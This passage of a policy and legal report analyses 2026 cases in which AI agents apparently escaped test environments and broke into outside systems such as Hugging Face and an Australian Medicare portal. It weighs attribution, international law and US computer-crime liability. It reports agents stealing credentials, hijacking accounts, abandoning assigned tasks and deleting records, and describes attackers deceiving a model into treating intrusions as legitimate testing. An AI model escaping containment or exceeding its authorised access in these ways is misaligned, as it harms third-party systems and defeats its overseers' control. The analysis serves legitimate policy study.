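On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later concluded that Astra had. In one test, Astra combined flaws in a web browser so that opening a file was enough to give it control of the computer. In another, it started with an ordinary account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the system.

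Both times, OpenAI itself decided that its model had crossed the threshold or could not be shown to be below it. No law required a government body to confirm the decision. An executive order of June 2026 allows federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers take part voluntarily. A company that assesses its own model has a reason to avoid a risk rating that brings expensive safeguards. OpenAI did declare the higher level in this case, and the Zero Energy results give its judgement some independent support.

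The threshold measures what a model can do, so it does not directly show how often the model will act without instruction. It still matters for accidental access because OpenAI's safeguards at this level must cover unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by people. These safeguards must also apply during development, when most of the year's intrusions happened.

### Senator Warner and the classified systems

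At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos had needed only hours, rather than weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner said he had this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that developers should have to test advanced models before release.

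Many people on social media took this to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an authorised test of the government's own defences. Any access Mythos gained during the test was therefore not unintended.

It is much less clear what Mythos did. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes neither Rudd nor any written finding. An unnamed official told Finley that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the account (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*). Shashank Joshi, whose Economist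 article spread the quotation, said that reading it literally would be a mistake and that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

The public record therefore supports the claim that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in some highly sensitive systems during an authorised exercise. It does not establish how many systems were involved, whether the model broke into any of them, or how much access and human help it had at the start. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so a model that can find flaws from inside one would not necessarily be able to enter it by accident. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the administration that Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", which suggests that the weaknesses matter more than this model.

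### Is accidental access a national security problem?

Police and courts already deal with most computer break-ins. The argument that governments should instead treat accidental access by AI agents as a national security problem depends on several premises, each open to objection.

#### Agents can reach systems that matter to the state

Zero Energy shows that some models can defeat a well-built network without help, and the Medicare case shows that an agent looking up statistics can end up running commands on a government server. An agent with the same persistence and more ability might reach something much more sensitive.

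None has done so yet. The three cases graded above fall at level 1 or 2 on the American scale, and the most sensitive networks have human defenders, whom AISI's simulation left out. This record is less reassuring about future models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, could not solve Zero Energy at all, but a model released within months solved it every time.

#### Developers cannot reliably contain their agents

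The year's disclosures suggest that several of the best-funded AI companies could not consistently keep agents inside their test environments. If operators could do this, the problem would be reduced to one of routine security practice.

Competent isolation would probably have stopped most of these failures, as sceptics argue. But even AISI, which exists to study dangerous behaviour and publishes guidance on sandboxes, had not reconsidered its use of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Because isolation works only when every operator keeps up with every new model, it will sometimes fail.

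#### Criminal law has nobody to pursue

Criminal investigation has the same difficulty as deterrence, because nobody may have meant to break in. The operator may also be in another country.

The lack of a culprit is the weakest premise in the case for treating an AI intrusion as a national security matter. Many serious harms, such as industrial explosions and oil spills, have no criminal behind them, and governments deal with them through safety rules, inspections and compensation, without the intelligence services. The lack of a culprit is a reason to regulate developers, but it is a security argument only if the harm is also large enough to threaten the country.

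#### Governments may mistake an accident for an attack

Hugging Face did not know for a week whose agents had broken in. If the victim had been a defence ministry during a crisis, its government might have blamed a rival state and responded before anyone learned whose agents they were.

However, governments regularly discover foreign spies in their networks and seldom respond with more than protests, sanctions or expulsions, so the danger of a rash response is small in normal times. It is greatest when two states are already close to conflict and the intrusion reaches military or essential systems. Even a small chance of a mistake in that situation would justify a good deal of preparation.

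#### Only security agencies can see the whole pattern

The victim of one intrusion cannot tell whether the same AI agents have entered other organisations. A security agency can compare reports from many victims, add classified information and warn other organisations.

The drawback of involving such agencies is secrecy. Australia withheld the findings of its Medicare review, so other evaluators can learn very little from it. AISI, by contrast, published a detailed account of its own mistakes that other evaluators can learn from, told GitHub (which hosted the targeted project) what its agents had done there, and planned an independent review by METR. A public body that investigates accidents, as many countries have for aviation, could also collect reports from many victims and would have more reason to publish what it found.

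These premises justify treating an accidental intrusion as a security matter only if it reaches government networks or essential services, exposes credentials for such systems, or still has no known source. Unknown sources are included because nobody can tell on the day an intrusion is discovered that it was an accident. Security agencies would have good reason to take part until investigators identify the operator, and could then pass a case like Hugging Face to regulators and the courts.

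## Telling an accident from an attack by a state

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and, in international law, also whether a state is responsible for it. A government needs to know both before it can sensibly accuse another country, and the first is much harder to establish when the intruder is an AI agent acting alone.

### The usual clues

Investigators often start with infrastructure, meaning the servers an intruder worked from and the accounts used to pay for them. Spies and criminals tend to reuse these, so one careless rental can link several operations. An AI agent, however, may not rent anything. The agents that entered Hugging Face worked from an application belonging to a customer of Modal, an American cloud company. Tracing the traffic would have led to Modal and that customer, who had no part in the attack. Hugging Face recovered logs from the machine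 the agents used, according to the forensic summary that Schneier quotes, but still could not say whose agents they were.

Investigators also compare an intruder's software with earlier cases, because some groups use the same malware for years, but an AI agent can write new code for each target. Identifying the agent's model reveals little about who is running it, since anyone can download an open model and run it in any country. Sherman (2026) warns against judging a model's effect on security by its country of origin in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. At Hugging Face, American models carried out the attack and a Chinese model helped with the defence.

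Human intruders have habits, such as keeping office hours, making mistakes typical of their first language and reusing favourite techniques. AI agents work through the night, and two operators running the same model may leave very similar traces. An agent's behaviour can therefore be good evidence of which model was involved but poor evidence of who was running it.

Motive is the least reliable clue. A person who steals defence plans probably works for someone who wants them, but an AI agent may be pursuing a goal that makes sense only inside its test. Even after OpenAI had explained the test, Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers, but most were looking for information about the scorer. Without OpenAI's explanation, the theft of private source code and cloud credentials would have looked like ordinary espionage.

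### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI admitted its role on July 21. Between those dates, the public knew the intruder only as what Ingram's *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* calls "an unidentified agent". On July 20, Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the company's use of a Chinese model in its defence had attracted more notice than the attack itself.

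The two companies solved the case when they found they were both dealing with the same stolen credentials. This was strong evidence, because an unrelated intruder would be unlikely to have the same credentials. But finding the match depended on an alarm inside OpenAI, on staff who preserved the files, and on a company willing to call its victim, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done.

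#### The activity in May

A developer may not know what its own agents have done. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he and other researchers thought this resembled an attempt to map or test the network, but found no evidence of a breach.

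OpenAI had disclosed part of this in August, when it reported that an agent had used a stolen credential to reach a biology-related file. The probing appeared to be more extensive than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

Two outside experts supported the attribution. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee", and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective agreed. Experts could make such comparisons only because OpenAI had already admitted to other intrusions, and nobody had a comparable record in July. If researchers attribute a case because it resembles earlier ones, and then use it to attribute later cases, a single mistake can also spread.

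In the RubyGems case, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found the activity. A developer could therefore honestly but wrongly tell a government that an intruder is not one of the developer's AI agents.

### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier's hypothetical changes one fact about the Hugging Face intrusion, the nationality of the company that built the model. Stella Biderman, who leads the AI research non-profit EleutherAI, similarly told the Washington Post that people would consider such an intrusion by a Chinese model "an act of cyberwarfare", as quoted in NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. Neither she nor Schneier explains how the crisis would develop, but it could plausibly go as follows.

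1. Hugging Face discovers an intruder it cannot identify and goes to the police, as it did in July.
2. Researchers link the intruder's behaviour to a Chinese company's model. American officials see stolen source code and credentials at a firm that supplies much of the AI industry, and suspect preparation for a supply-chain attack.
3. The company says that a test went wrong. Washington doubts this, partly because China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Beijing denies any involvement.
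4. The president comes under pressure to act before investigators have finished, and orders sanctions or a covert cyber operation.
5. Beijing believes the company's account, so it regards the American response as unprovoked and retaliates.

The first three steps require no one to behave unusually, but the fourth and fifth are much less certain. NonZero describes a more extreme path, in which a non-state group uses an AI agent to black out part of the US power grid, American commentators blame China, and retaliation by both countries leads to war. The article does not predict this within the next year or two, but argues that even a low probability justifies serious effort to reduce it.

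Shashank Joshi of The Economist replied that the United States would be unlikely to wrongly blame China for such an attack, and that retaliation in cyberspace has usually stayed limited. An unnamed AI policy specialist told NonZero that officials "wouldn't jump to a conclusion". NonZero answers that both replies assume competent intelligence staff and a president who listens to them. Joshi's argument is the stronger one for ordinary intrusions, since states have tolerated much spying. His evidence is less helpful for a long power cut that kills people, because there are few past cases and a leader would have little time to decide.

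#### Evidence that could calm a crisis

The most useful evidence would be records from before anyone discovered the intrusion: the task the agent received, the limits its operator set, and the logs of how it got past them. The agent's chain of thought would help explain why it chose the target. Similar intrusions against victims in the developer's own country would also make espionage a less likely explanation. The developer's conduct afterwards matters too, including how quickly it warned the victim, cancelled credentials and deleted stolen data.

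A rival government would want someone other than the developer to check all this. OpenAI allowed outside investigators in, and ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident* notes that both their report and OpenAI's also appeared in Chinese. Publishing in Chinese was sensible and easy, but it would be much harder for a Chinese developer to admit American investigators, or the reverse, because the records would expose trade secrets and details of how the models attack systems.

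#### Why "it was an accident" is hard to check

The developer holds nearly all the evidence, can choose what to release, and could generate false chains of thought in large quantities. Genuine chains of thought can also mislead, because an agent's reasoning during a real attack may repeatedly describe it as a test if the attackers deceived the agent. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code product against about 30 organisations after getting the model to treat the work as legitimate security testing, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

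A state could exploit this by running operations through a friendly company's testing programme. The state would keep the intelligence from any intrusion that went unnoticed, and the company would apologise for a faulty sandbox if one was discovered. Investigators would have to look for patterns over a longer period. Accidental intrusions should hit many targets of no intelligence value, as they did in 2026, so a run of supposed accidents at defence ministries would be suspicious, as would any later use of the stolen data. These patterns take months to appear, which is too slow to help in a crisis that develops in days.

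### The suspected ARTEX intrusions

On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into several government agencies' systems with ARTEX, a tool people use to direct AI agents in deliberate attacks. Almost nobody suggested that the breach was an accident. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* relays the story and China's denial. The Chinese embassy objected to the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China" and called for new international rules.

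The systems involved differ in sensitivity. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* describes the CIA system as an unclassified system for analysing open-source intelligence, and cites an Associated Press report that no classified information was involved. The other suspected intrusions affected the FBI's National Crime Information Center and Agriculture Department systems.

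A good deal remains unproven.

- The FBI's public alert of November 13 described the use of ARTEX in attacks, but did not connect the tool to the breaches at US agencies or blame China for them.
- Microsoft found a China-aligned group using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. This does not show that the same group entered the agencies.
- Investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained especially sensitive information.
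- The origin of the tool is a weak clue. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that a Chinese engineer released it in the summer to help organisations improve their defences, and that attackers then adopted it. By early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

US officials may have classified evidence that fills some of these gaps. The public case relies on unnamed officials and on specialists who told the Times that so many intrusions at once was odd.

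Investigators in the ARTEX case are looking for the people who chose the targets. After an accident, investigators may find only an operator who didn't choose any targets. President Trump responded mildly to the suspected breaches, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us." His response supports Joshi's view that governments absorb espionage without much escalation, but it is little evidence of how he would respond to an attack that caused a power outage.

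### When a state answers for a developer

The main legal text is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely rely on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Four Articles matter most for a private developer, and the table applies them to the OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

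| Article | When the state answers | The Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One of its organs acts, such as a ministry or an intelligence service | OpenAI is a private company |
| 5 | A body outside the government uses public powers that the law has given it | Researching medicine costs in a model test uses no public power |
| 8 | A person or group acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | No published evidence of US instructions or control |
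| 11 | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | No known US statement adopts the intrusion |

On the public evidence, the United States is not responsible for the agent's entry. Contracts with OpenAI, or powers to inspect its models, would not change this. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that general influence over a group does not make a state responsible for the group's violations. The state must have had effective control of the operation in which they occurred, a test the court confirmed in 2007.

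The same rules would protect China in Schneier's hypothetical. A general legal duty to help the intelligence services is not an instruction to enter Hugging Face's systems, and state ownership of the company would not by itself make its conduct the state's. China would be responsible if its officials had ordered the intrusion, or if the government later adopted it as its own, which would take more than declining to condemn the company.

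The case is different when an intelligence service launches an AI agent against a foreign ministry and the agent strays into a hospital's network. Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Articles were written with people in mind, but it would be odd if a state could avoid this responsibility by using a program instead of an officer. The Articles also contain no general requirement of intent, so whether an accident excuses the state depends on the obligation it has broken.

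### Harm from a state's territory

A state that did not carry out an intrusion may still have had a duty to stop it. The classic authority is the ICJ's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, which concerned British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It inferred that Albania knew about the mines from the close watch it kept on the channel, which would have made it very hard to lay them unseen, and not merely from its control of the waters.

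In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including a similar rule for cyberspace that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts carried out with information technology. According to a 2021 UN report, a state that learns of such activity should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it, but need not monitor everything on its networks. Only states and certain other international bodies can commit "internationally wrongful acts", so a purely private accident may fall outside the norm's wording.

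Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a study by independent experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, treats due diligence as a binding duty. It applies the duty to operations that affect another state's rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for that state. Most of its experts thought the duty required a state to stop harmful activity it knew about, but not to take general preventive measures.

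Australia would struggle to show a breach in the Medicare case. The break-in took about an hour, OpenAI apparently did not discover it for weeks, and nothing public suggests that the US government knew in time to intervene. The consequences were also modest. An intrusion after July would give a victim a somewhat better argument, because the US government knew by then that OpenAI's agents could escape, but that would not show that it knew about the particular attack.

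Australia and the United States also disagree about the law. Australia said in 2017 that a state aware of a wrongful act committed from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it if it can. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general legal duty of due diligence.

### Does unintended entry breach sovereignty?

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that only states can violate sovereignty. On that view, OpenAI's agent could break Australian law without breaching Australia's sovereignty, because its conduct was not attributable to the United States.

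Even if a US agency had been running the agent, its entry might not have violated sovereignty. The Tallinn experts agreed that remote operations causing physical damage can violate sovereignty and that those causing a loss of function sometimes do, but they could not agree on whether anything less serious does. They also considered it a violation to interfere with inherently governmental functions, such as paying social benefits, but the agent did not disrupt Medicare.

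Governments are just as divided. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that current law contained no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. France said in 2019 that a state's unauthorised penetration of French systems can itself violate its sovereignty. The African Union's common position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access by a state to systems on another's territory as unlawful. Under that rule, a US agency's entry into the portal would have been unlawful however little it copied.

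### Countermeasures and necessity

Countermeasures are acts that would normally break international law but are lawful because they respond to another state's wrongdoing. Articles 49 to 53 of the 2001 text allow them only against the responsible state, and only to make it comply with its obligations. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. The injured state should normally ask for compliance and give notice first, but it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

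Australia has no apparent basis for countermeasures over Medicare, because it cannot show a wrongful act by the United States. It can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, known as retorsion, such as cancelling talks or refusing to buy OpenAI's products. Most of the likely responses in Schneier's hypothetical, including visa bans and limits on chip exports, would usually count as retorsion too. A covert attack on Chinese computers could need a stronger justification. If the United States chose the wrong culprit, the Commission's commentary indicates that it would bear the risk of its mistake.

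States disagree about the rules for responding to cyber operations. Britain does not accept that a victim must always give notice before responding to a covert one. Estonia said in 2019 that countries not directly injured may join in countermeasures, and France rejected this the same year.

Necessity, under Article 25, is more relevant to an AI accident because it does not require another state to be responsible for the harm. A government may rely on it when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm another state's essential interests, and the government must not have contributed to the emergency. Germany and the Netherlands accept that a state may invoke necessity even when it does not know who is behind a cyber operation. For example, a government might disable a foreign server from which an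 unidentified agent was shutting down hospitals. The Medicare intrusion fell far short of this standard because it was over before Australia knew of it and the agent threatened no essential service.

*Corfu Channel* also limits how a victim may collect evidence. After the explosions, Britain swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission, partly to use them as evidence, and the Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. A state that breaks into a foreign developer's servers to find out whether an intrusion was accidental could face the same objection, at least from governments that regard such entry as unlawful.

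### The US-China incident channel

Asking the other government directly would be safer. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day. The governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

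The channel grew out of talks between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the US had proposed a way for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). According to *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (Arab48, 2026), the talks covered uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In November, Bessent described the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

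InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion in Schneier's hypothetical would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

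By early December, neither government had publicly reported using the channel or announced that it was in operation. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The channel may still have been used, since governments sometimes keep such contacts secret.

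A working channel could slow the escalation in Schneier's hypothetical by letting Beijing report an accident before Washington had settled on a culprit, but it could not prove that the report was true. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington could not have warned anyone about the RubyGems attack in May, because OpenAI's staff reportedly did not know then that their agents were responsible.

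## Whether the developer has broken computer crime law

A state is seldom responsible for what a private developer's agent does, so a government that wants to hold someone responsible will usually pursue the developer under domestic criminal law. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, which carries criminal penalties and also lets some victims sue. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face would almost certainly be guilty under it. But in the agents' case, a prosecutor could prove much of the offence but would struggle to show that anyone intended the access, because nobody told the agents to break in.

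### The elements of a CFAA offence

The broadest offence in the Act, § 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Access means gaining entry, which the agents plainly did when they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The dispute is therefore over who the law considers to have gained entry.

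In practice, almost any computer on the internet is a protected computer, because the definition covers computers used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. It also covers computers abroad whose use affects American commerce or communication, so a US prosecutor could try to apply it to Australia's Medicare portal. Federal systems have extra protection under § 1030(a)(3), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a US agency's non-public computer without authorisation, even if the intruder takes nothing. The offence for classified information, § 1030(a)(1), is narrower and applies only to someone who knowingly gained access and then wilfully passed the information on or kept it.

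The leading case on authorisation is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court treated access as a gate that is either up or down. It held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his department's policy forbade only his purpose. The law firm Ropes & Gray pairs this ruling with *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, took a similarly narrow view of how the law applies to collecting public data. An agent that reads the Securities and Exchange Commission's public pages is therefore probably safe, even if it breaks the site's terms. At Hugging Face, by contrast, agents used stolen credentials and software flaws to get past closed gates. The Census Bureau case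 is less clear, because the agent used somebody else's login to fetch data that was already public.

The word "intentionally" is the main obstacle to finding that the developer broke the law. Congress substituted it for "knowingly" in 1986 to punish deliberate intrusions rather than "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones", according to the Senate committee's report.

The offences in § 1030(a)(5) require damage, unlike an offence under § 1030(a)(2). The Act defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying files may not meet this definition. Adding new workloads to Hugging Face's clusters probably does, and Claude Opus 4.7's deletion of a company's records certainly does. Loss is separate and covers a victim's reasonable costs, such as those of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems. A victim who sues usually has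 to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and a few days of a security team's time could easily cost more than that.

### Intent, recklessness and damage

The three offences in § 1030(a)(5) differ in what the defendant must have thought about the damage.

| Provision | What the defendant must have done | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly caused the transmission of a program, code or command | Intent |
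| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation | None, but the access must cause both damage and loss |

Only (A) can apply without intentional access, but it requires intentional damage. Mythos 5's malicious PyPI package was a transmission of code, but as far as is known, no Anthropic employee knowingly sent it or intended it to damage the 15 systems that ran it.

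Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see more promise in (B). They argue that a company could be liable if it deliberately disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks. That may well be reckless, but the recklessness in (B) concerns the damage, and a prosecutor first has to prove that the access was intentional. A company can be very careless about whether an agent will get out without intending it to enter anyone's computer.

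One of their precedents, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limitation, because Porsche meant to reach the car's system even though it didn't mean to harm it. A federal court in Georgia found that the car's owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage.

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA also bars civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. A victim who sues OpenAI for building an insecure sandbox or training a reckless model would risk having the claim barred, and would do better to argue that OpenAI itself gained access to the victim's computer.

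### The argument against the developer

A prosecutor could argue that an AI agent is a tool of the company that runs it, so the agent's access to the victim's computer was the company's access. The prosecutor could then argue that this access was intentional, because the company knew that agents of this kind sometimes access systems they were not meant to.

#### The agent is the company's tool

The best support for this step is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can find and buy goods for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not allowed in its store, and sued in a federal court in California in November 2025. On March 9, 2026, the judge barred Perplexity's agents from protected areas of the store, as Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reports. She relied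 on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which held that a company that accessed Facebook on behalf of its users needed Facebook's permission as well as theirs.

The Ninth Circuit paused the order within days and vacated it on August 4. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, this was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The panel reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

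On September 10, the court refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the August ruling concerned only a temporary order. Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), updated on November 29, reports that the case is returning to the district court and that Amazon has amended its complaint.

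The ruling makes it hard for a developer to blame the agent, because a tool cannot be the offender. But the person using the tool in Amazon's store wanted the shopping done, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted a break-in at Hugging Face. Treating the agents as tools therefore does not show that anyone else committed the offence.

#### The company ran the agent, so the access was the company's

*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, suggests that the August ruling may offer developers "a measure of protection". That is a fair reading for a shopping assistant, but most of the reasons that helped Perplexity don't apply when an agent escapes from a test.

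Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray concludes that the outcome depended on this design, and that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a third party's servers directly. OpenAI's agents worked from OpenAI's test environment and first reached the internet through OpenAI's package store. They later moved to an application on Modal's machines, but an attack through a hijacked computer is still carried out by the intruder.

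The shopping assistant was also acting for a customer who had a valid Amazon account and had asked for the purchase. The panel worried that Amazon's interpretation could make such customers criminals. OpenAI's test involved no customer. The agents had no account holder's permission, and if anyone used them as tools, it was OpenAI.

Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes replacing the test of where the software runs with a test of whose task the agent was carrying out. A company whose agent carries out a user's task would be presumed to share the user's right of access, but would lose that right if it used the session for its own purposes. Wu draws on agency law, under which an employer is not liable for an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own. The proposal suits the growing number of agents that run on their developer's servers, but it gives no clear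 answer for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI set the agents' task, but that task was to exploit a named flaw in a test program, and the agents abandoned it.

OpenAI could make a similar argument about corporate criminal liability. Federal courts hold a company criminally liable for offences that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. This rule requires an employee who committed the offence, and an AI agent is not an employee. If the agent cannot have a guilty mind in law, there is also no guilty mind of the agent's for a court to attribute to the company.

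The panel did not decide whether a provider's control over its agent could count as gaining entry. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supported Amazon, complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). A court could reasonably treat OpenAI as the one that accessed Hugging Face, because OpenAI chose the task, ran the agents and alone could stop them. When a testing firm or a customer runs the agent, the same reasoning suggests that the operator, not the developer, accessed the system.

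#### The company knew that such agents stray

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking*, published in late July 2026, describes intent as very hard to prove when an agent does something its operator could not have anticipated, but makes an exception for operators that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or had seen similar incidents. OpenAI's own report in August disclosed earlier warnings. Its staff had seen agents on the internet in May and had repaired the package store after a break-in in early July, so the company cannot easily claim complete surprise.

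A developer can know that its agents sometimes misbehave without knowing that they will enter Hugging Face. The staff who repaired the package store did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen. A prosecutor would have to combine what several people knew, and courts are reluctant to infer guilty intent from innocent knowledge held by different people.

Wilful blindness could fill part of this gap. It allows a court to treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. An operator that switched off its logs to avoid learning where its agents went could well qualify. The public record on OpenAI shows poor communication and bad judgement, but not deliberate avoidance of the truth.

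#### The access was therefore intentional

This conclusion does not follow even if all three premises hold. Someone who drives with bad brakes may know that a crash is likely, and may deserve punishment, without intending to crash. Courts sometimes infer intent when a person was practically certain of a result. OpenAI had run many evaluations without a known intrusion on this scale, so it could have foreseen the risk of one but could hardly have been certain it would happen.

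Anthropic has a different defence, which is that it intended only access it was entitled to authorise. It told its models to break into computers, which is closer to an intentional intrusion than anything OpenAI ordered. But it meant them to attack practice targets and believed the models had no internet connection.

The legal position would change if an operator learned that an agent was inside a stranger's network and let it continue, because the operator would then be knowingly allowing the access. OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done at Hugging Face until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Prior knowledge also makes a second accident legally riskier for a developer than a first, particularly if the developer reran the same test with the same fault.

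### The Morris worm

Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), the closest precedent for an experiment that got out of control. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He wanted to show how poor network security was, and he designed the worm to use little computing time so that nobody would notice it.

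The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris expected some administrators to make their computers falsely report that they did, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check. Copies piled up, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities.

Morris argued that he had not intended the harm, but the federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction. It held that the CFAA, as it then stood, required prosecutors to prove that he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to stop them working or cause a loss. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

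A developer therefore cannot escape liability by showing that an intrusion did more damage than expected. But Morris intended the intrusion itself, even though he did not choose each victim. He wrote his worm to guess passwords and exploit flaws in other people's machines, and released it onto the network so that it would spread. OpenAI, by contrast, put its agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Cohen and colleagues are right that *Morris* shows a person can be guilty after a program acts "without further direction", but the case does not remove the need for an intentional intrusion at the start.

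A developer would come much closer to Morris if it gave an agent open internet access and told it to break into any system that might help with its task. The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents open internet access in July, but its instructions named the permitted targets, which suggests the institute did not intend the attacks on anyone else.

### California's wider wording

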